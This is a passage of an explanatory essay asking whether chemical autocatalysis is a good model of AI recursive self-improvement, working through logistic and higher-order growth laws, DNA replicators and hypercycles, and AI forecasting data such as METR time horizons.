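# Is Autocatalytic Growth a Good Model of Recursive Self-Improvement in AI?

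## What are autocatalysis and recursive self-improvement?

Autocatalysis is a kind of chemical reaction in which one of the products speeds up the reaction that makes it. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems. Both are feedback loops in which having more of the product makes further production faster. Chemists have studied autocatalysis since the nineteenth century and can calculate in advance how fast a simple mixture will react and where it will stop, but nobody can yet make such predictions for recursive self-improvement. If the two processes work alike, AI forecasters could borrow much from chemists, especially about when growth slows down.

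### Autocatalysis

A chemical reaction turns some substances, the reactants, into others, the products. Hydrogen peroxide, for instance, breaks down into water and oxygen, but so slowly that shops can sell it in bottles. Adding a little manganese dioxide speeds up the breakdown enough to make the liquid fizz. Manganese dioxide is a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged, so it can act again. It lets the reaction follow a different route, which has a lower energy barrier. The uncatalyzed reaction continues too, so the total rate is the sum of the two rates.

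A catalyst has no effect on where a reaction ends. A bottle of peroxide gives off the same amount of oxygen with manganese dioxide or without it, only sooner. (If a catalyst could shift the end point, adding it and taking it away again would yield energy each time, and one could build a perpetual motion machine.)

An autocatalytic reaction produces its own catalyst, which in most catalyzed reactions comes from outside. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald introduced the idea in 1890, after observing that water splits a compound called gamma-valerolactone faster as the reaction proceeds. The reaction produces an acid, which acts as the catalyst.

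The same thing happens with many esters, a large family of compounds that includes aspirin. Water splits an ester into an acid and an alcohol (a reaction called hydrolysis), and acids catalyse the splitting. There is hardly any acid at the start, so the chemist has to add some or wait for the slow uncatalysed reaction to produce it. Each ester molecule that splits then adds more acid, which makes the remaining ester split faster.

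After the slow start comes an exponential phase, in which the acid grows by a nearly constant percentage per unit of time because there is still so much ester that the loss hardly matters. As the ester runs short, the reaction slows and the amount of acid levels off, even though the flask holds more catalyst than ever. This last stage is called saturation. Plotted against time, the amount of acid follows an S-shaped curve, and a short rate equation can generate the whole curve. The ester still available at any moment is the reactant pool, S, and the acid is the product, X.

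### Recursive self-improvement

The AI version of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a hypothetical machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those could design even better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

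The last step is doubtful because a machine's ability to design a better machine doesn't imply that the next improvement will be as large as the one before. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop. The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated the missing premise, which Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports as the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. Acid in a flask meets a similar condition automatically, since twice the acid splits ester about twice as fast while the ester lasts, but software doesn't do so automatically. Yampolskiy's example is a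 program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might gain 20%, the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the example shows that a program can improve itself without setting off runaway growth.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues say that its origin is unclear but that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001 on. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky used it to mean self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its skill at some task. In Yampolskiy's version, the system "gets better at getting better". By that definition, a system that buys more memory has not improved itself recursively, but one that engineers a faster kind of memory might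 have.

By 2026, definitions of recursive self-improvement had diverged widely. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback, uses a broad definition that includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly peter out. *When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds: "We are not there yet." About a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had quoted an Anthropic research agenda that used the term for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and Anthropic said it was already seeing signs of this. Whether recursive self-improvement had begun by mid-2026 therefore depended on which of Anthropic's two definitions one used.

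Other definitions require improvements to build on one another. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a sequence of systems, each helping to produce a successor that can make further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. People may take part, but the gains have to continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise defines recursive self-improvement by whether improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It does not require one AI to rewrite its own code, and it uses a separate term, autonomous recursive self-improvement, when AI does most of the work with little human direction.

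The term "recursive self-improvement" mixes two separate questions: how much of the research AI does, and whether the gains build on each other. A company could hand all its research to AI and find each improvement smaller than the last, while another that still employs many human researchers could get compounding gains from AI assistants. The speed of progress doesn't show whether gains are compounding, either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues mostly replace the disputed term with "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning a growth rate that keeps rising although no outside input (people, chips, money) grows.

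The inclusive definition works better for a comparison with chemistry. Chemists call the splitting of an ester autocatalytic even though the slower, uncatalysed reaction continues alongside the catalysed one. Human research without AI help looks a lot like the uncatalysed reaction, because it started the process and continues alongside AI-assisted research. From here on, recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems, whether or not humans remain involved.

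### What the loop consists of

There are several such loops, and the most direct runs through the code that trains AI models. Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude some code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. People choose the goal and the measure of success, so the test covers one small, well-defined part of research. Still, faster training code lets a company train a better model on the same chips, and that model can then work on the code. Google DeepMind's coding agent, AlphaEvolve, is a more literal example of the loop. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*,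 the algorithms it works on include those for training the models it runs on.

Another loop involves training data. *Transformer* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, OpenAI researcher Sebastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which one model generates data to train the next. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that AI is already creating or selecting better training data for its successors.

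Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates two loops involving the chips that AI runs on: a chip technology loop, where AI designs better chips, and a chip production loop, where AI and robots build more of them. The technology loop has started on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues list improvements to circuits in production chips among the things AI has already achieved. Forethought expects the production loop to be the last to run without people and the slowest to complete a cycle, since it involves building new factories.

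### Who has made the comparison

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to calling recursive self-improvement autocatalysis. It describes a control system that keeps changing its own components while it runs, learning some new ones and deleting others that perform badly. Nivel and colleagues wrote that such a system can be seen as an autocatalytic set, a collection in which each member can be made with the help of other members, so that the set as a whole catalyses its own production. The designers supply a "seed", a small starting body of code, much as a chemist might add the first drop of acid. They built a prototype, which learned to hold a spoken and gestural dialogue with people by watching others do it.

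They put "bounded" in the title for three reasons. First, the designers give the system a mission it has to respect. Second, the system cannot rewrite some of its parts, such as the management of its motivations. Third, its processing power, time, memory, input and knowledge are limited. This third bound is the closest thing in their account to a reactant pool, though processor time, unlike ester, is resupplied every second.

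Two years later, Yampolskiy's survey described the idea as a proposal to formalise recursive self-improvement. The architecture, AERA, is still under development in Reykjavik. Its initials originally stood for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture and now also stand for Autonomous Empirical Reasoning Architecture. This precedent is less useful here than it seems, because Nivel and colleagues used autocatalysis to describe how a system maintains and rebuilds itself, not how fast it grows or what its growth curve looks like.

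Writers on history and technology have used the word for growth itself. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond attributed the widening technological gap between the Old World and the New partly to the fact that "technology catalyzes itself" (quoted in Athenarium's *The motivating question*). One of his reasons, recorded in the reading notes *Diamond Guns Germs Steel*, is that "advances depend on previous mastery of simpler problems". Diamond also applied the word to early farming. As the sociologist Frank Elwell explains in *The Implicit Ecological-Evolutionary Theory of Jared Diamond*, a growing population forces people to obtain more food, and more food allows more children to survive. Food and population each make more of the other rather than of themselves, so the pair is closer to an autocatalytic set than to Ostwald's acid. *Technology networks* (2017) took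 the idea of autocatalytic sets from ecology and applied it to the study of innovation.

Most people who model the growth of AI use the same family of equations as chemists use for autocatalysis, but never mention chemistry. Forethought introduces its growth law with a population of animals. Cunningham and colleagues start from an economist's model of how ideas accumulate. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote similar laws for the growth of knowledge in the *SingularityisNear Appendix*. Equations for a quantity that feeds its own growth are not specific to any one science, so sharing them with chemistry is weak evidence of any deeper likeness. A chemist's model is more specific because it also specifies what gets used up.

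### Three tests of a good model

To be a good model of recursive self-improvement, autocatalysis should first give the right growth curve: a slow start, a period of exponential growth, then a levelling off. Forethought sensibly counts a growth model as successful if, over a substantial part of the path, it fits better than equally simple rivals and explains why growth is speeding up, even if it breaks down later. But matching the curve is an easy test to pass, because many processes produce an S-shaped curve. A chemist who finds one in laboratory data concludes only that the reaction may be autocatalytic. The test is even weaker early in the process, because the first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential that never levels off.

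A stricter test is whether the model's parts correspond to real, preferably measurable, parts of AI development. The product and the catalyst seem easy to identify, since capable AI systems are both what the research produces and what speeds it up. But "more AI" could mean more copies of a system, cheaper systems or smarter ones, and these need not grow together. The reactant pool is harder to identify. It would have to be something in AI research that, like the ester, shrinks as the product grows.

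The hardest test of the model is whether it predicts when growth will slow. A chemist who knows how much ester went into the flask can calculate, before the reaction has properly started, how much acid it will produce. No comparable calculation exists for AI. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend runaway growth into an S-curve, as they typically do in finite natural systems, but write that the point where this happens in AI research is unknown. Anthropic also allows that its exponential trends may turn out to be S-curves, and says it has not yet seen them bend. To improve on the obvious prediction that growth in a finite world will level off some day, the chemical model has to let someone identify the resource that corresponds to the ester, estimate how much of it there is and say roughly when it will run low.

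## How does an autocatalytic reaction grow, and why does it stop?

A few lines of algebra are enough to work out how much acid a flask of ester will produce, and when. They begin with the simplest autocatalytic reaction there is:

S + X → 2X

A molecule of the reactant S meets a molecule of the product X and turns into a second X. Real reactions usually need several steps to do this. *Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms for Modeling Autocatalysis and Hypercycles* describes a mechanism in which two substances, A and B, slowly combine into C. C then reacts with more B to form D, and D reacts almost at once with A to form two molecules of C. Because the step from C to D is the slow one, the cycle runs at a rate proportional to the amount of C, and one can write the whole cycle as a single autocatalytic step. The Landolt reaction, between bisulfite and iodate, fits this mechanism.

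### From encounters to a curve

In a well-stirred flask at a steady temperature, doubling the amount of S doubles the number of encounters between S and X, and so does doubling the amount of X. The reaction rate is therefore proportional to both:

dX/dt = kSX

Here dX/dt is the amount of new product per hour, S and X are concentrations in moles per litre, and k is the rate constant, which reflects how readily molecules react when they meet. Chemists find k by experiment.

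In a closed flask each reaction removes one S and adds one X (two come out, but one went in), so the total N = S + X stays fixed. That leaves only one unknown, because S is whatever part of N has not yet become X:

dX/dt = kX(N − X)

As the product accumulates, the factor X speeds up the reaction and the factor N − X slows it down. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives kNX − kX². The first term alone produces the exponential growth that Thomas Malthus described for populations in 1798. Pierre-François Verhulst added the second term, which slows growth, in 1838, as Yaari, Stauffer and Solomon (2008) recount in *Intermittency and Localization*. The full equation's solution is the logistic curve.

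To find it, put everything that contains X on one side:

dX / [X(N − X)] = k dt

The fraction 1/[X(N − X)] equals (1/N) × [1/X + 1/(N − X)], and both of those pieces integrate to logarithms. Writing X₀ and S₀ for the starting amounts, the result is

X/S = (X₀/S₀) e^(kNt)

So the ratio of product to remaining reactant grows exponentially from beginning to end, at the constant rate kN, although the product itself does not. Replacing S by N − X once more and rearranging gives the product alone:

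X(t) = N / (1 + (S₀/X₀) e^(−kNt))

As time passes the exponential term shrinks towards zero and X approaches N. The reaction stops because there is no S left to convert.

### A flask with numbers

Suppose the flask holds 1 mole per litre in total (N = 1), of which 0.001 is product added as a seed, and k is 1 litre per mole per hour. The formula then gives these values:

| Time (hours) | Product X (mol/L) | Pool S (mol/L) | New product per hour (mol/L) | Growth rate of X (% per hour) |
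|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.019 | 98 |
| 5 | 0.129 | 0.871 | 0.113 | 87 |
| 6.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 50 |
| 9 | 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 11 |
| 12 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.6 |

Little visibly changes in the flask for the first three hours, at the end of which only 2% of the total is product. Chemists call this slow start the induction period. The product's percentage growth rate is highest during this period. It doubles about every 42 minutes, but doubling a thousandth of a mole adds only another thousandth. While S is still close to N, the equation is nearly dX/dt = kNX, which is exponential growth at the rate kN. This is the exponential phase, and mathematically it includes the induction period.

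The flask makes the most new product per hour when X and S are equal, because that is where the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest. On the curve this point is the inflection, where the slope stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. Setting X/S to 1 in the solution gives its date:

t = ln(S₀/X₀) / (kN)

For this flask that is ln 999, or 6.9 hours. X climbs from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in only 4.4 hours. The second half of the curve is the first half rotated by 180 degrees, so the last of the S disappears exponentially, at the same rate kN at which X first grew.

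The size of the seed has little effect. A seed ten times smaller delays the inflection by only 2.3 hours, to 9.2 hours, and each further tenfold cut adds another 2.3 hours. The ceiling barely changes. Doubling N with the original seed has a much larger effect, bringing the inflection forward to 3.8 hours and doubling the ceiling.

The size of the pool therefore sets both how fast the reaction goes at first and how much it makes in the end. (Strictly, N is the pool plus the seed, but the seed is tiny.) Verhulst's equation for populations has no such link, because one can choose its growth rate and braking term separately. To get slow growth towards a high ceiling, a chemist has to lower k, for instance by cooling the flask.

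The last column of the table matters for the comparison with AI. Dividing dX/dt by X gives the percentage growth rate, which is kS. Since S can only shrink, this rate is highest at the start and falls from then on. During the 6.9 hours in which the reaction makes more product every hour, the percentage growth rate halves, so whether the reaction is "accelerating" depends on which rate one means. Self-sustaining acceleration, the rising growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues look for in AI, cannot occur in this flask. It requires either a higher order of autocatalysis or a pool that grows.

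### Starting without a seed

If X₀ is zero, dX/dt = kSX is zero too, and stays zero for ever. Real flasks get going anyway, thanks to the slow uncatalysed reaction. Adding this background reaction, with its own rate constant k₀, gives

dX/dt = (k₀ + kX)S

At first the k₀ term dominates and the product grows linearly. Once X is much larger than k₀/k, the catalysed route dominates and growth becomes exponential. *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* uses the same rate law, with the pool held constant, to distinguish these two kinds of growth.

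With the background reaction included, the rate equals k(X + k₀/k)S, so the reaction goes exactly as fast as if the flask had an extra seed of size k₀/k. If k₀ is 0.001 per hour in the example, an unseeded flask reaches its inflection after 6.9 hours, just like the flask with a seed of 0.001. A background reaction ten times slower delays the inflection by about 2.3 hours. An unseeded flask therefore needs the background reaction to get started, but the speed of that reaction has little effect on the timing and none on the ceiling. The background reaction also cannot make the percentage growth rate rise. That rate becomes (k₀/X + k)S, which falls even faster at the start because k₀/X shrinks as product accumulates.

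*Autocatalytic and oscillatory reaction networks that form guanidines* describes a reaction network whose growth follows an S-shaped curve. There is a lag at first, while slow side reactions release a few molecules of a thiol (a sulphur compound). Each thiol molecule then gives rise to two, and growth is exponential until the starting materials run low. To confirm that autocatalysis caused the S-shape, the chemists repeated the reaction with small amounts of a thiol added.

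A reaction can follow an S-shaped curve without any feedback. *Shedding Light on Synthetic Autocatalysis* (Kaur and Barham, 2025) gives an example in which the starting material quickly turns into a long-lived intermediate, which then slowly turns into product. The decisive test is to add product at the start, in increasing amounts. In an autocatalytic reaction, this speeds up the early stage and removes the induction period. The chemist Ronald Breslow did this with the formose reaction, which makes sugars from formaldehyde, and the induction period disappeared when the mixture contained some of the reaction's products from the start.

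### How closely real reactions follow the curve

Arcadia, Dombroski and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging autocatalytic reactions for chemical domain image classification*, used the dependence on the seed to build a simple image recogniser. Their reaction joins two kinds of molecule with the help of copper, and its product makes the copper a better catalyst. They first ran the reaction with a range of seed concentrations, measured how long each sample took to get halfway, and fitted a formula based on the logistic curve to the times. They then encoded a picture of a starfish as drops with and without catalyst and mixed the drops in different proportions, one mixture for each possible answer. The first mixture to reach its halfway point gave the recogniser's answer. The "starfish" mixture got there 6.5 minutes before any other, and the measured times differed from the simulated ones by 2%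 on average.

The fitted formula also had a term for the pool, with a value of 2.8 millimoles per litre, but the starting materials in the wells could have made about 300. Arcadia and colleagues used the equation only as a template for the timing and did not try to model the copper chemistry, so the mismatch was not an error. Still, a logistic formula can predict times very well even when its value for the pool is wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

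Peng, Plum and colleagues (2020), in *An ecological framework for the analysis of prebiotic chemical reaction networks*, asked more generally when an autocatalytic cycle grows logistically. They modelled reversible reactions in a vessel through which a solution of "food" (their word for the reactant) constantly flows. For the simplest cycle, they found that growth is approximately logistic if the seed is much smaller than the food supply, because the total of food and product then stays nearly constant. In a closed flask, that total is constant whatever the size of the seed.

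A backward reaction lowers the ceiling. If two X can also turn back into S and X, with rate constant k_b, a closed flask levels off at kN/(k + k_b) instead of N. When the two rate constants are equal, growth stops with half the pool unused. The early growth rate is still kN, because the backward reaction needs two molecules of X to meet and there is hardly any X yet. The rule that the pool sets both speed and ceiling therefore holds only for reactions that run practically one way, like the one in the table. Otherwise, two flasks with the same early growth rate can level off at different amounts of X.

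In Peng and colleagues' simulations, cycles with several intermediate substances also grow roughly logistically once the proportions among the intermediates have settled. The intermediate used as the seed affects the early growth rate but not the ceiling. Growth departs most clearly from the typical logistic curve when two cycles each use the other's waste as food. Fast growth then starts only after a long delay.

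### Why early data reveal so little about the ceiling

In a second flask with ten times the total (N = 10), a rate constant ten times smaller (k = 0.1) and the same seed of 0.001, the product would start growing at almost the same rate as in the first, because kN is 1 in both. After three hours the first flask contains 0.0197 moles of product per litre and the second 0.0200, a difference of less than 2%, although their ceilings differ by a factor of ten. A rough measurement could tell them apart only after five hours, when the figures are 0.129 and 0.146.

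The solution can be rearranged as X = X₀e^(kNt) × (S/S₀), so the product falls short of a pure exponential by exactly the fraction of the pool that the reaction has used. If measurements are accurate to 5%, the ceiling has no visible effect until about 5% of the pool is gone. In the first flask that takes four hours, and the inflection is then less than three hours away. In practice the slowdown is even harder to detect, because researchers usually have to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate looks much like the start of a slowdown.

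Statisticians call this a problem of practical identifiability. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from structural identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited perfect data would pin it down, and practically identifiable if the data one actually has can do so. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but early in the curve it is not practically identifiable. More observations, less noise, or outside knowledge such as a physical constraint can help. Chemists rely on outside knowledge when they weigh the ester before it goes into the flask.

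AI forecasters have met the same difficulty with the best-known graph of AI progress. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. Its first analysis found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. They wrote that data alone could not rule out either exponential or logistic growth, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a firm forecast of their own.

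A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the fitted ceiling is under five hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model released after the analysis departed from the curve. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours), which puts even the lower bound far above the fitted ceiling.

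Ge and colleagues also had a more elaborate model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers began to train into them in 2024. It places the second inflection at 6 June 2026 and stays close to METR's exponential until about July. METR's published horizons end with Mythos in May, so we can't tell from them whether this model was right. The two flasks illustrate METR's own reason for not fitting a logistic curve, which is that small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is available.

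Growth is also easier to measure in chemistry, because a mole of acid is the same amount throughout a reaction, while an hour of time horizon may not be a constant unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The two researchers do not dispute the exponential trend, but if the scale is uneven, a bend in the graph may come from the scale itself. METR also warns that its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If later models had bunched together just above that mark, the cause might have been a shortage of long tasks.

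Ceilings can still be predicted. Astral Codex Ten points out that one can forecast an epidemic from how quickly the disease spreads, how likely people are to recover and how many are susceptible. The number of susceptible people corresponds to the reactant pool, and health officials can estimate it before the epidemic slows. For AI, forecasters know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies can build them, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data.

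Even a rough estimate of the pool can help date the slowdown. The two flasks' ceilings differ tenfold, but their inflections come at 6.9 and 9.2 hours. If the early growth rate is known, a tenfold error in the estimated pool shifts the predicted inflection by 3.3 doubling times. If AI progress followed this curve with a doubling time of seven months, the error would be just under two years.

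## Is autocatalytic growth always exponential at first?

The flask in the previous section went through an exponential phase because its reaction rate was proportional to the amount of product. Not every autocatalytic reaction behaves like that. In some, doubling the product raises the rate by only 41%, and in others it quadruples the rate. While the pool is so large that its shrinkage hardly matters, one equation covers all these cases:

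dX/dt = kX^p

The exponent p is the order of autocatalysis, and k now includes the constant pool. Doubling X multiplies the rate by 2^p, so the 41% increase corresponds to p = 1/2 and the quadrupling to p = 2.

### Three growth laws from one equation

Dividing by X^p and integrating gives, for every p except 1,

X(t) = [X₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

For p = 1 the integral is a logarithm and the solution is X₀e^(kt). With k = 1 and X₀ = 1, the growth looks like this:

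| Time | p = 1/2: (1 + t/2)² | p = 1: e^t | p = 2: 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Chemists call growth with p = 1/2 parabolic and growth with p = 2 hyperbolic, after the shapes of the curves. (Some writers, including those of *Nonequilibrium entropic bounds for Darwinian replicators* (2017), use "autocatalytic growth" for the hyperbolic kind alone, which makes every autocatalytic process sound explosive.)

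In the exponential case, the product doubles every 0.69 units of time. In the parabolic case, the first doubling takes 0.83 units and each later one takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. In the hyperbolic case, the doublings take 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 units and so on. These times add up to 1, so the product doubles infinitely many times before t = 1, where the curve has a finite-time singularity.

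The percentage growth rate is kX^(p−1). As product accumulates, this rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1. If p is above 1, growth can therefore sustain its own acceleration even with a constant pool, so the exponents in AI growth models matter a great deal.

Every order above 1 leads to a singularity, though it may be a distant one. With k and X₀ still equal to 1, the singularity occurs at t = 1/(p − 1), which is t = 100 for p = 1.01. By t = 10, the p = 1.01 curve has grown about 38,000-fold, compared with 22,000-fold for the exponential. An exponential with a 5% higher growth rate would have grown about as much, so distinguishing the p = 1.01 curve from an exponential takes very good data.

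In *The monetary growth order* (2012), the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry apply the equation to bank deposits. Ordinary compounding at 5% multiplies any deposit by 148 in a century. With an order of p = 0.95, one euro grows 87-fold but a billion euros only 5.5-fold. They meant this as a serious proposal to central banks. The example also shows that a small change in the order matters a lot once the quantity is large.

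### DNA that blocks its own copying

Von Kiedrowski had found p = 1/2 in 1986, in the first DNA that copied itself without enzymes. *Templates, autocatalysis and molecular replication* (Bag and von Kiedrowski, 1996) describes the experiment, which started with two short pieces of DNA, CCG and CGG, and a chemical that joins them into the strand CCGCGG. In DNA, C pairs with G, and paired strands run in opposite directions, so CCGCGG can pair with another CCGCGG. A finished strand can therefore act as a template, holding one piece of each kind end to end, in position for the chemical to join them into a copy of the strand.

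But the copy then sticks to its template, and neither strand can hold new pieces until the two separate. Chemists call this product inhibition. Von Kiedrowski found that the rate of copying rose only with the square root of the amount of template.

Fellermann and Rasmussen (2011), in *On the Growth Rate of Non-Enzymatic Molecular Replicators*, derive the square root from the balance between paired and single strands, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let X be the total amount of finished strand, F the part that is free, and D the amount of paired strands, each pair containing two. Joining the pieces is the slow step, so pairing and separation have time to reach equilibrium. Two free strands have to meet to form a pair, which makes the amount of pairs proportional to F²:

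D = KF²

Here K measures how strongly the strands hold together. The total is then

X = F + 2D = F + 2KF²

If nearly all the strands are in pairs, the F on its own is negligible and

F ≈ √(X/2K)

Only free strands make copies, so if the supply of pieces is constant, the copying rate is proportional to the number of free strands, F. F is proportional to √X, where X is the total amount of DNA, so p = 1/2. Quadrupling the total DNA only doubles the number of free strands.

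The approximation fails when the product is scarce, because free strands then rarely meet. If X is a hundredth of 1/(2K), the full equation gives 99% free strands and nearly exponential growth. If X is a hundred times 1/(2K), less than 10% are free and the order has dropped to about 0.53. In theory, then, parabolic growth starts out exponential, although we may never observe that phase. In von Kiedrowski's original system, most of the product came from pieces that joined without a template, and the growth curve wasn't even S-shaped. A later version with a chemically modified piece did produce an S-shaped curve, whose early part looked like a parabola.

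The order also depends on which strands one counts, since copying is first-order in the free strands but half-order in the total. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) uses this distinction to reconcile the square-root law with its finding that the free replicators follow a logistic-type law.

### What exponential growth requires

For growth to stay exponential, each new copy has to separate readily from its template. According to Bag and von Kiedrowski, this should happen if a template binds two loose pieces more stably than it binds a finished strand. Usually the finished strand is bound more stably, because binding two separate pieces reduces entropy more than binding one.

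Paired strands tend to stay together instead of separating and replicating (Strazewski, 2019, *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*). Chemists have found ways around this. Von Kiedrowski's group fixed the templates to a solid surface, released each copy, and attached it elsewhere on the surface, where it became a new template.

Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism*, got exponential growth by stirring. Their replicator is a ring-shaped molecule that stacks into fibres, which grow only at their ends. Stirring breaks the fibres, and each break creates two new ends. They added different amounts of fibre to otherwise identical samples, compared the initial rates and obtained an order of 0.996 ± 0.166. Because that margin includes values below 1, they also simulated the mechanism and got an order of 1.000.

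Without breakage, the simulated order fell to about 0.5, for a reason unrelated to strands pairing up. If new fibres form at a steady rate and never break, the number of ends grows in proportion to time and the amount of product in proportion to time squared, which is parabolic growth again. An order of 1/2 therefore isn't enough to tell what is limiting the reaction.

In *Design principles, growth laws, and competition of minimal autocatalysts*, Sakref and Rivoire (2024) investigated whether something about simple molecules rules out exponential growth unless a chemist intervenes. They modeled about the simplest autocatalyst they could define, in which spheres of types A and B join to form a pair, AB. An existing AB can act as a template, holding another A and B close together so that they join sooner. The average time for one cycle is the time it would take with no free product around,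 plus the extra time the template spends stuck to finished products. Only the extra time depends on how much product there is, so exponential growth requires it to be negligible.

Sakref and Rivoire found two ways to meet what they call "special conditions", both with a constant supply of A and B and very little spontaneous joining. One is for the spheres to bind each other very weakly, so that finished products seldom block a template. The other is for them to bind very strongly, so that almost every new product stays on the template that made it and few free products are left to block others. But copying is fastest at intermediate strengths, because weakly bound spheres separate before they join and strong binding delays the release of the product. A high order thus tends to come with a low rate constant. The order exceeded 0.9 over a wide range of settings but never quite reached 1, and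 it depended on concentrations as well as on the molecule. These results come from theory and simulation, but they remove the supposed need for enzymes, heating cycles or elaborate molecular machinery.

### Hypercycles and higher orders

The best-known proposal for growth faster than exponential is the hypercycle, an idea from research on the origin of life that the chemist Manfred Eigen developed with Peter Schuster in the 1970s. Copying errors limit how long an early self-copying molecule could have been, and so how much information it could carry. *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025) explains how the hypercycle would get around this limit by dividing the information among several molecules in a ring, each of which catalyses the copying of the next.

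The smallest hypercycle has two members, X and Y:

X + Y → 2X + Y

X + Y → X + 2Y

A new X forms only when an X meets a Y, so the rate is kXY. If X and Y are equally common, the rate becomes kX², and growth is hyperbolic.

*Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) simulated this pair on a grid with a million sites, each with room for one molecule, and found that the same two reactions could produce hyperbolic, parabolic or exponential growth. When copying was slow enough for the molecules to mix, they multiplied hyperbolically until the grid was full. When copying was fast, the molecules formed a dense cluster that could grow only at its edge, and their number rose as t², which is again parabolic growth. Growth was exponential when one of the two kinds copied itself and broke down much more slowly than the other, and so remained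 rare.

Some real reactions have orders above 1, so Sakref and Rivoire (2023) are too sweeping when they write, in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, that no experiment has yet demonstrated an autocatalyst that grows faster than exponentially. *Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms for Modeling Autocatalysis and Hypercycles* cites the reaction of tetrathionate with chlorite, in which the order for hydrogen ions is at least 2 and sometimes reaches 3. This is higher-order autocatalysis but not a hypercycle, because hydrogen ions carry no information from one generation to the next. Higher-order autocatalysis also doesn't require an improbable collision of three molecules. The same paper describes a scheme in which the product quickly and reversibly attaches to a reactant, and the combination then reacts slowly with a second molecule of product,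 so that the rate depends on X².

*Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms* also objects to classifying growth by its order at all. In its simulations, whether a reaction looks sluggish or explosive depends mainly on how much faster the catalysed route is than the uncatalysed one, and a reaction with p = 1/2 can take off before one with p = 1. So it's a mistake to infer speed from the order, but the order still determines whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls as product accumulates.

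### Several autocatalysts, one resource

The order also affects competition between autocatalysts. Chemists usually picture this in a flow reactor, where fresh resource flows in and the mixture flows out at the same rate. A product disappears from the reactor unless it forms at least as fast as it washes out.

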